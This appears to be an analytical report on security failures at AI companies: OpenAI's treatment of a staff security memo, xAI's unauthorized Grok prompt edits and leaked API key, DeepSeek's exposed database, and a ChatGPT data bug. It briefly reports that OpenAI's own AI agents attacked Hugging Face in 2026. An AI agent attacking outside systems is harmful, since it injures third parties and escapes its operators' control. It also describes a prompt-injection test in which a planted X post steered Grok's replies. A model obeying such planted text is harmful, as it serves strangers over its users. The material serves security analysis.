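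OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. She said its recent actions showed the security program "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company also pointed to its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024. Its previous head of security, Matt Knight, had told the Times that year (in a passage reprinted by The Star) that OpenAI "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". None of these replies directly addresses the complaint that leaders heard the warnings and did too little.

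Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its strategy. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of the two people said that in August 2026 Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If so, this was a large commitment of the resources that employees had said were missing. It came three years after the memo, and only after outsiders and OpenAI's own AI agents had each caused a serious security incident that summer.

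Two OpenAI employees also warned senior executives that the company was not properly supervising its newest models during tests of their abilities and safety, according to e-mails that The New York Times reviewed. The Times reported the warnings on September 29, 2026, and the Turkish newspaper Sözcü summarized the story in *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* ("AI safety was neglected at OpenAI"). Executives told staff to run the tests as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI did not add further safety protocols despite their warnings.

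These e-mails are stronger evidence than anything public about Aschenbrenner's dealings with HR, because they record what people wrote at the time. They show that a warning reached executives. It is a separate technical question whether the extra protocols would have prevented the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Aschenbrenner's memo was about a different risk, foreign spies getting in, but both cases involve the complaint that executives put speed ahead of a precaution their own staff had asked for.

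### How well the warning holds up

The memo's text is not public, so readers have to judge its accuracy from Aschenbrenner's description and its title. He was worried about the theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets, and the evidence for the concern about algorithmic secrets is much better.

The forum intrusion and the broad internal access that employees described to Reuters support Aschenbrenner's concern about secrets. In July 2026, outside researchers broke into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's monorepo. That break-in can't show what OpenAI's defenses were like three years earlier, but it makes his concern hard to dismiss as alarmism. No source reports that anyone has stolen OpenAI's model weights.

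The title claims more than the evidence supports. Calling OpenAI "China's leading AI lab" implies that China was already benefiting from OpenAI's research, or could do so whenever it liked. Nothing public supports the first reading, though the second is roughly what the other employees told Reuters. The title was meant to provoke busy executives into reading the memo, and it may have worked, but it also gave anyone who disliked the message a reason to call Aschenbrenner unconstructive.

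The HR employee's reported remark about racism is also hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell what HR was objecting to without seeing the memo. Worrying about a foreign government's spies is a normal part of protecting valuable technology, but a proposal to treat Chinese colleagues as suspects would be different, and possibly unlawful. Aschenbrenner said his concern was about foreign actors, and there is no evidence that he proposed treating colleagues that way.

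### Whether the firing was retaliation

Whether the memo's warning was correct does not settle whether OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in retaliation for it. The case for retaliation depends mainly on what OpenAI told him when it fired him, and his wording varies during the interview. He first says OpenAI made it "very explicit" that the memo was a major reason for the firing. When Patel asks whether he means sharing it with the board, he says he means the warning he received for the memo.

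Under the second version, OpenAI found what it regarded as a leak and chose the harsher penalty because Aschenbrenner already had a formal warning. Employers do this routinely. OpenAI could then sincerely say that his concerns did not lead to his departure, since in its view the leak did. But by his account, the warning was for giving directors information about the company they oversaw. If that did not justify disciplining him, the warning should not have made the later penalty harsher.

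Commentators tended to use the stronger version. Transformer used the phrase "fired for raising security concerns to board" in its headline. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* (2024) that the leak claim was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete, but stressed that this was only one side of the story. He also noted that OpenAI had not denied the claims after more than a week. Bourgeois's denial in July addressed the cause of the dismissal.

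Other explanations for the firing are plausible. At least several months passed between the memo and the firing, and the board crisis of November 2023 divided the company during that time. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the employees' letter, pressed leaders to keep their public commitments, and questioned whether OpenAI should build critical infrastructure with authoritarian states. If management wanted him out because of his opinions, those disputes may have mattered more than the memo. He also said that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him. If the promotion came after the HR warning, it weakens the idea that managers had been looking for a way to remove him ever since he went to the board.

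He may also have been difficult to work with. One current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Aschenbrenner conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic about security. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, remembered him taking up a neglected project to watermark ChatGPT's output and pushing it forward.

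Goldman also reports that two people said they overheard Aschenbrenner tell the head of another AI company, at a holiday party, how many specialized AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the company head both denied this through spokespeople. Goldman says the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing.

The memo probably contributed to the dismissal, judging by the public evidence, because Aschenbrenner's account is specific and OpenAI has disputed its conclusion without contradicting the details. This evidence does not establish that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext. The written HR warning and a record of the final meeting would be far better evidence than either side's public statements.

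### The planning document

Aschenbrenner defends sending the document to outsiders by saying that it contained nothing sensitive and that colleagues did the same all the time. He says he checked it beforehand and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but it did not work for people outside the company. He regarded the 2027–2028 planning date as public because OpenAI had announced a four-year goal when it launched the superalignment team.

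The two statements overlap only partly. The July 2023 announcement gave a research project a four-year deadline, which falls in mid-2027. The line in Aschenbrenner's document, as OpenAI reportedly described it, was about when the company should plan for AGI and its lack of timelines for preparing. A rival could learn a little from that line that was not in the announcement, but not much, given how freely OpenAI's leaders talked about the subject.

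Whether Aschenbrenner broke a rule depends on OpenAI's policy, which the company has not publicly specified. Many employers treat any internal document as confidential until someone approves its release, however harmless its contents. Under a policy like that, he broke the rule, and the common practice he describes would bear only on whether dismissal was a fair penalty. If the policy covered only sensitive information, his editing may have been enough to comply.

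This defense is also in some tension with his memo. Someone who thinks foreign spies can easily steal a company's secrets should be wary of sharing internal plans with three more people at organizations whose security he can't check. In his favor, he shared the plans as a Google document from his OpenAI account, which left a record of who had access. A person trying to leak secrets would be unlikely to choose that method. The record also weakens the charge that he was unforthcoming, since OpenAI could look up the recipients.

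### The route from staff to the board

Giving the memo to directors differed from sending a document to outsiders, because directors are entitled to know about the company's weaknesses. Patel raised with Aschenbrenner the objection that he had gone outside the regular chain of command, then noted that OpenAI's board is supposed to make sure the company follows its mission. Aschenbrenner had also tried the regular route first, by showing the memo to members of leadership.

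Management still had some reasonable grounds for concern. A document listing a company's security weaknesses is useful to an attacker, so its author should not share it casually. Directors who receive private memos from individual employees may also act on one person's view without hearing from the people who run security. A company can address both concerns by giving staff a secure way to reach the whole board and asking the head of security to respond there. A formal warning is a much harsher response, and other employees who hear about it are likely to keep their worries to themselves.

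Directors need such a route because managers control most of what they hear. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter* took its title from another of her claims. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an independent review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over "product safety or security". That finding does not rule out Toner's claim about safety processes, because the directors could have received poor information about safety and dismissed Altman for other reasons.

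On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for better whistleblower protection. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The signatories asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, according to the text thezvi reproduced. They said that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, are insufficient. Aschenbrenner's memo illustrates this gap, since a company can have poor defenses against spies without breaking any law.

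The letter's most disputed demand was that companies should not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that such disclosures can be "outright dangerous" and that the policy would let safety staff decide for themselves what to release. He said that AI companies had long tolerated employees voicing their worries in public as long as nobody shared confidential information. His objection to public disclosure is serious, but it doesn't apply to telling the board. The board is usually the better audience for a security flaw, because a public description could help an attacker before engineers have fixed it.

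OpenAI opened its anonymous reporting line in March 2024, after Aschenbrenner's memo and about a month before it fired him. The line might not have protected him, because he had already shown the memo to colleagues and managers, and anyone who saw the same arguments reach the board would have guessed the author. Anonymity works best for people who have not yet spoken up, but most people raise a worry with their own team first. For them, the more useful protection is a written rule against disciplining anyone for telling a director about a security problem, with the board deciding any case in which management says an employee abused the rule.

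## xAI's explanation that employees changed Grok's instructions without permission

Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, produced political material that embarrassed the company. Grok answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed the February and May episodes on changes someone made to Grok's instructions without permission, and the July episode on a faulty software update. By xAI's account, it had two insider incidents within three months, but critics suspected that the company's leadership had ordered the changes.

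### How one edit reaches every conversation

Each time a language model replies, software places its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, and the model processes both. An edit to the prompt therefore takes effect in the next reply. Retraining changes the model's weights, which takes far more computing power and time and gives colleagues more chances to notice.

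Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very fast, and didn't care about side effects, would edit its prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Platformer contrasts this with "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its chatbot keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To do this, Anthropic's researchers had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and amplify them.

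Instructions often have side effects because a model does not execute them the way a program executes code. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. An instruction about one subject can therefore affect answers about another.

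Developers edit prompts often. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word prompt for Claude and found many "hotfixes", including one that names the US president because Claude's training data ended before the inauguration. A company that works this way needs several people who can make changes quickly, so edit access deserves the same protection as an administrator's password.

Outsiders can also influence Grok's answers, though less than employees who can edit its prompt. Grok 3 searched X for relevant posts as it answered, so a stranger could plant instructions in a post, a technique called prompt injection. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, described a February 2025 test by Fabian Stelzer, who posted a made-up keyword along with disguised instructions. When someone later typed the keyword, Grok replied with a haiku praising a product. Locking the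 prompt file doesn't prevent this, but the technique works only in conversations where Grok retrieves the planted post.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore Musk's critics

In late February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could read the instruction because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt.

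Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X. He said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved at any point.

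Babuschkin seems to have conceded more than he intended. If his explanation is true, one employee could change the live instructions of a public product without anyone else's approval, and xAI learned of the change from its users. The employee's previous job doesn't explain why xAI's software accepted the edit. Babuschkin nevertheless concluded that "the system is working as it should", evidently meaning that open prompts had let the public catch the mistake. Open prompts do give xAI an advantage over a company that hides its prompts, but the public can object only after an instruction has gone live.

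Reverting the line may not have restored Grok's earlier behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. When someone asked for openness about such controls too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". The tests do not prove that xAI deliberately softened Grok's answers, because chatbot answers vary between attempts and Grok's depend partly on what its searches find.

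### May 2025: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

On May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to X users with text about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. Users got these replies to questions about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO's streaming service and a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok replied with an apology and then often returned to the subject. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

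xAI published a statement late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies, and it had "circumvented" the company's review process for code. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly.

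Less than two days after the edit, xAI publicly stated when and how it had happened and admitted that an internal control had failed. OpenAI never announced the intrusion into its forum. This comparison is slightly too favorable to xAI, since anyone on X could see Grok's replies and silence would not have concealed the incident. Still, a company under the same pressure could have blamed a "glitch" and said nothing more.

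The phrase "rogue employee" has a weaker source than most retellings suggest. CNN attributed it to xAI, but the quotation in its story comes from a reply that Grok posted beneath xAI's statement, and a chatbot has no information about an internal investigation beyond the text someone gives it. xAI itself referred to an "unauthorized modification" without saying who made it, although its promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review implies that an employee did. xAI did not reply when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone and whether it would identify the employee.

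The exact instruction is also uncertain. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a version that, according to The Decoder, called for broad skepticism of "mainstream narratives". Platformer warned that chatbots invent things and that nobody should trust Grok's account of its own prompt in a case like this.

Such an instruction might also explain a May 15 reply in which Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. By May 19, xAI had not said whether this reply was connected to the South Africa replies, which had stopped on May 14. If the same edit caused both, part of it apparently remained in effect after the South Africa replies stopped; otherwise, Grok had a second fault. xAI could have settled this by saying when it restored the old prompt.

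### July 2025: old instructions in new code

The July episode began with changes that nobody called unauthorized. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR reported that the line also required such claims to be well substantiated, and that another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Users read the new text and accused xAI of tilting Grok to the right, as *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8.

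That same Tuesday, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked a user over a Jewish surname. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and stopped the bot from posting text. Many observers, including Willison at first, thought the line had caused the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday, July 11, in a long apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces in part. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated software that feeds into the Grok bot. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer meant to use, and stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produce the behavior. They blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to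 offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing.

The apology was much more informative than the May statement. xAI gave a start time, a duration, a mechanism and the offending text, and did not blame any individual. The timing is also consistent with its explanation, since the outburst followed the Monday-night update more closely than the weekend's edits. But xAI removed the approved "politically incorrect" line on the day of the crisis, which suggests that its engineers suspected that line too. The later explanation does not rule out that the line contributed.

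Willison quotes a broader objection from the developer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small prompt change would not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. If a few sentences were enough to make Grok do so, its training had left it with weak defenses, and even strict control over who may edit the prompt would not fix that.

### What became of the three promises

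xAI's May statement contained three promises.

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change and give feedback.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI kept the first promise within days, which put it ahead of most of its competitors. In a comparison of eight developers, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited only xAI and Anthropic with publishing the prompts of their leading systems. (The institute dates the first Grok incident to February 2024, a year too early.) Anthropic's published prompts leave out descriptions of the tools that Claude can use, so xAI was not alone in publishing an incomplete set.

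Publishing the prompts let outsiders measure how xAI's edits had shifted Grok's answers. New York Times reporters did this by putting 41 survey questions on politics to Grok under successive versions of its prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In mid-July 2025, xAI also used the repository as promised, after finding that Grok 4, when asked for an opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. Willison found the resulting change on GitHub, a new line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

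But July also exposed the repository's main gap. Willison looked for the lines xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts and found that the one about offending the politically correct had never appeared in the repository's history. Someone reading every published edit that week would have seen the "politically incorrect" line but missed the text xAI blamed. Willison pointed out that xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI said it would publish the corrected prompt, but no source reports that it automated the process.

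Another gap came to light when Grok's website exposed instructions for its "personas", which are roles that users can choose. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents, compiled that November, includes no personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes one that xAI had instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Because users choose the persona, this does not show that xAI wanted ordinary Grok to spread the idea.

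xAI then stopped updating the repository. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 dates the latest change to the prompts to September 2. In spring 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on an independent tracking site, listed the last change as six months old. In September 2026, the xAI page, by then under the name SpaceXAI, dated the last change to November 18, 2025, although the company had updated several of its other repositories in the previous few weeks.

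During the gap of about ten months, xAI probably changed its prompts without publishing the new versions. It may instead have left every published prompt untouched, but that would be surprising for a company that had edited them several times in a single month. Outsiders cannot be sure, so they can no longer assume that the text on GitHub is the text Grok receives, which defeats the purpose of xAI's promise. The company is still open about some of its work. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, and Willison found the tool's system prompt in it.

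The second promise, enforced review, is the most important of the three, and outsiders have the least evidence about it. xAI has not described the new checks, and no source reports that an auditor tested them. The July incident does not prove that xAI broke this promise, because the company did not say that anyone had skipped a review. Reviewers may have approved the software update without noticing that it revived old instructions, or the new checks may have covered the prompt files but not the code that assembles them.

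Another xAI product gives some reason for doubt. In August 2026, DiResta and Robertson reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that xAI had stopped reviewing edits to its AI-written encyclopedia four months earlier without announcing it. This isn't direct evidence about Grok's prompt, but it shows that a review process at xAI can lapse without the company telling outsiders.

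The July incident was also the first serious test of round-the-clock monitoring. xAI said it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. The update had gone live at 11 p.m. the night before and ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so xAI took at least three hours to switch the bot off after noticing the problem. xAI did not say when the first bad replies appeared, so it is unclear whether the night shift missed anything.

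It is also unclear whether xAI's own staff noticed the problem first. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), Grok's account said on the Tuesday evening that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it find problems quickly. This suggests that the public noticed first, as it had in February and, by every available account, in May.

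### Rogue edit or approved edit

The May explanation looked suspicious to many people because this was the second unauthorized change in a row that suited Musk, xAI's owner. Musk was born in South Africa and has long claimed that white people there face genocide or persecution. He made several such claims the day after the incident, in a week when the Trump administration was admitting white South Africans as refugees. The February edit had also protected him personally.

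The pattern fits several explanations, however. Musk may have ordered the edit, or an employee may have acted alone because they shared his views, wanted to please him, or wanted to make him look ridiculous. The crudeness of the edit makes the last explanation more plausible, because such an edit was likely to discredit the claim it promoted. We can therefore infer little from the content of the change about who authorized it. The time, 3:15 a.m., is not much more help, since the person who made the edit could have been avoiding colleagues or working late under instructions.

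Musk's role in later, approved changes is better documented. After Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's favorite concerns. The Times found in its tests that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

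This evidence supports both sides. Complaints from xAI's leadership could lead to changes overnight, which makes an informal order in May easy to imagine. But Musk could change Grok openly, so he did not need a secret edit. The word "unauthorized" could also cover a change that a senior person requested. If an engineer made it without the required review, xAI could truthfully say that the edit violated its policies.

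xAI could have narrowed the possibilities with records that a company of its kind should have. A change log would show which account made the edit, from which device, and whether anyone approved it. Login records would show whether the account's owner was really using it. Messages from the preceding days would show whether someone had asked for the change, and a description of the bypass would show whether the editor had exploited a flaw or used a privilege that senior staff held anyway. xAI published none of this. It could have protected the employee's privacy by giving the person's role and leaving out the name.

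The login records also matter because an intruder with a stolen password could have made the unauthorized change in the middle of the night. A company that assumes breach would check for this before blaming an employee, and would say that it had checked. xAI mentioned a thorough investigation in its statement, but not a search for an intruder. If the account was stolen, reprimanding the employee would have left the thief's access in place.

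The most likely explanation for both edits, based on the public evidence, is an insider acting outside the rules, because xAI's statements are specific on that point and nothing contradicts them. It is unclear whether a superior wanted the May edit. In February, xAI explicitly denied that Musk was involved, but its May statement, as quoted in the press, contains no such denial.

### A review that software enforces

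Even if xAI's explanation is true, the company still bears some responsibility, because an unauthorized edit can reach users only if the company's systems allow it. In February, according to Babuschkin, an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, someone bypassed xAI's review process. After the first incident, xAI knew that one person could change the prompt, and it had almost three months to make review compulsory before the second.

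A review rule can be a policy that people are supposed to follow or a technical barrier. With a technical barrier, the software that runs the chatbot accepts a new prompt only from a protected repository, and the repository accepts a change only after a second person approves it. No one can approve their own change. This has to apply to founders and administrators too, because an attacker or an impatient executive would use an exception for senior accounts first. The barrier stops both a disloyal employee and someone using a stolen employee account, so it protects the company even before the company knows which of them is responsible.

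Reviewers should also check the complete prompt as the model receives it. In the July incident, Grok's final instructions came from more than one source, and an update to the surrounding code altered them. Before release, an automatic test could ask the chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions and compare the new answers with the old ones. Even a handful of questions about baseball or television would probably have caught the May edit. Releasing the change to a small share of users first would have limited the damage from anything the test missed.

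A common and fair objection to requiring approval for prompt changes is that it causes delays, since staff sometimes have to correct a chatbot within minutes. A company can meet most of that need by letting any engineer on duty restore the last approved prompt immediately, while always requiring a second person to approve new wording. If new wording is urgent, two people can approve it through an emergency process that alerts the security team and records their names.

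Enforced review would leave a record of who approved a change to the prompt. If xAI also published the live prompt to GitHub automatically, outsiders could see the change and ask the company to defend it. Review would not resolve the concern that Musk himself could direct a change, because a reviewer who works for him may approve whatever he wants.

### The key left on GitHub

While xAI was dealing with the aftermath of the February edit, a member of its technical staff had left one of its API keys in public code on GitHub. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a program to an online service, much as a password identifies a person. Anyone could copy the key and use it to query xAI's models.

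GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for such secrets, sent the employee an automatic alert on March 2, 2025. On April 30, it found that the key still worked and contacted xAI's security team directly. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site that published the story on May 1, the team told GitGuardian to report the problem through xAI's bug bounty program, and a few hours later the code repository disappeared from GitHub.

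The key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (given extra training for a special purpose). They included unreleased versions of Grok, and the names and behavior of some models suggested that xAI had trained them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who first publicized the leak, said that there was no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, but that the models might reveal details of internal work. Carole Winqwist, a GitGuardian executive, suggested that an attacker could also tamper with a model or plant malicious code. The story gives no evidence that the key allowed either, and querying a model gives an attacker much less control than editing its prompt.

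The leak exposed the key, but nobody has shown that a stranger used it. Removing the repository did not fully fix the problem, because anyone who had copied the key could keep using it until xAI canceled it. KrebsOnSecurity did not report whether or when xAI did so, and neither the company nor the employee answered the site's questions. Two weeks later, xAI took less than two days to explain the "white genocide" replies, which everyone on X could see.

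The first alert went to the person who had made the mistake and was therefore least likely to report it. xAI could have run the same kind of scan for its own keys, and could have issued keys that expired after a few weeks or gave access only to the models each employee needed. In July 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported a second leak of the same type. Marko Elez, who worked for the government cost-cutting body DOGE and not for xAI, had accidentally published a key that gave access to more than four dozen of xAI's models.

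## User data and internal files left exposed

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database of logs exposed, including users' conversations. Its low-cost R1 model had just taken the company's app to the top of Apple's App Store. The security company Wiz found the database, alerted DeepSeek, and published its findings after DeepSeek had closed off access.

### The DeepSeek database

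Researchers at Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems anyone could reach from the internet. They found about 30 web addresses, most of which led to harmless things such as the chatbot and its documentation. They then tried less common ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts different kinds of connection, and found two open ones that led to a database that required no password. They said the whole search took "minutes".

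The database ran on ClickHouse, an open-source program that many companies use to store and search logs. The researchers opened its command page in a web browser and listed its tables. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest dated January 6, 2025, including chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. Wiz did not estimate how many users the logs covered, and the number can't be inferred from the entry count because one conversation can produce many entries.

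Anyone who found the database had full control of it, which generally means they could copy, change or delete any record and add false ones. Wiz warned that, depending on how DeepSeek had set up the software, an attacker might also have read passwords and files elsewhere on the server and gained further access from there. Its researchers saw the chats and keys, but they did not test whether an attacker could go further, because they limited themselves to listing what the database contained.

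Someone who copied the keys could have used them to break into systems. As with xAI's leaked key, closing off access to the keys would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy, and Wiz did not report whether DeepSeek canceled them.

Wiz wrote that it told DeepSeek "immediately" and that DeepSeek "promptly" secured the database, but did not say when either happened. Wiz published its post on January 29, 23 days after the earliest log entry, dated January 6. The database may have been open for more or less time than that, because DeepSeek may have opened the ports after January 6, or opened them earlier and deleted the older logs.

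It is unclear what DeepSeek told its users. The company said publicly that week that a "large-scale malicious attack" had forced it to pause new registrations, as Nolan reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (2025). But neither Nolan nor Wiz quotes DeepSeek on the database or mentions a notice to users, so the public account of this exposure is essentially Wiz's. No source connects the attack with the open database. A company that assumes breach would have looked for a connection, since it knew that attackers were interested in its systems around the time the database was open.

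Neither account establishes whether anyone else had read the logs. There is reason to worry that someone had, because Wiz needed no stolen password or unusual skill to find them, and DeepSeek was one of the most talked-about companies in the world in late January 2025.

Wiz sells cloud security, and its post ends with customer testimonials and the offer of a demonstration, so it had a commercial reason to choose a famous target and stress the danger. But it also published the addresses, port numbers and table name, which DeepSeek could easily have disputed if they were wrong. The discovery therefore deserves more confidence than the warnings about what an attacker might have done next.

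### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

Almost two years earlier, OpenAI had exposed users' data to other users, and it published a detailed explanation within the week. To answer requests faster, ChatGPT's servers kept some user information in a temporary store, which they reached through a shared pool of connections. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. If a server canceled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and went to the next request, which could be from a different user.

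Usually this caused an error message. Occasionally the leftover data was the right type for the new request, and a user saw someone else's information. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source component that OpenAI had not written. The leaks followed a change OpenAI made to its own server at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 20, which caused a surge in canceled requests.

Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI's investigators then found that other users might also have seen personal and payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were the subscriber's name, e-mail address, payment address, card type, card expiration date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that Monday, repaired the bug and contacted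 the affected subscribers.

OpenAI's account is far better than any that has been given of the DeepSeek database. OpenAI gave the start time, the mechanism and the categories of data. It also sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py, so programmers outside the company could inspect the fix. The 1.2% figure is less informative because OpenAI did not publish the number of subscribers it was based on.

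Users had already noticed strangers' chat titles on their screens, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the bug as it did about the forum intrusion. Its handling of the two incidents therefore differed less than it appears.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

Press reports about the bug prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry that soon extended well beyond the bug. On March 30, 2023, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban conditionally in April and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024.

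The first charge in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) was that OpenAI had never notified the regulator of the March 20 breach, although it affected people in Italy. The other charges concerned the legal basis for training on personal data, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks, and an information campaign the authority had ordered. The €15 million fine covered all of these charges, not just the failure to report the breach.

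OpenAI did not notify the Italian regulator. In its defense, it pointed out that it had notified the Irish authority on March 23, within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and had included a count of the people affected in each country. It said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share this with its European counterparts. OpenAI emailed the affected users on March 24, including 440 in Italy.

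The timing weakens this defense, because OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on March 24, the day after it notified the Irish authority. The Garante argued that OpenAI had no base in the European Union when the breach happened, so no single authority could act for the others and Italy was entitled to its own notice. That may be correct in law, but failing to notify Italy did little practical harm, because OpenAI had told the affected people directly within four days.

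EU law requires a company to tell the people affected by a breach only when it poses a high risk to them. The Garante also argued that OpenAI, by e-mailing its users, had in effect admitted that the risk was high. OpenAI replied that the risk was not high and that it had written to them voluntarily. The Garante's argument could do harm if regulators adopted it widely, because cautious lawyers would advise companies not to send voluntary warnings.

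OpenAI challenged the fine in court, and on March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority for cross-border data processing. The Irish authority formally recognized OpenAI's Irish establishment on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

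The Garante argued that it kept its power over violations already complete by that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for that distinction. In her view, the Garante had opened the case lawfully, but because it had not yet reached a final decision, it should have transferred the case to Ireland as soon as the Irish establishment existed.

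The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not rule on the other nine. One of those nine disputed the duty to notify Italy, so the ruling doesn't vindicate OpenAI on that point. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the outcome a procedural defeat for the Italian authority that in practice "amounts to a defeat on the merits". By the court's reasoning, the Irish authority should have decided whether OpenAI was wrong to notify it alone.

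The Garante has since removed the decision from its website, with a notice that cites the judgment and describes the removal as temporary. Because the court annulled the decision, the fine does not prove that OpenAI broke its duty to notify.

### Seventeen days at Mixpanel

The November 2025 breach began at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that helped OpenAI study how people used the website for its API, the service through which programmers build on OpenAI's models. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset containing customers' details. According to Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, Mixpanel traced the breach to a fraudulent text message and says it serves more than 11,000 corporate customers.

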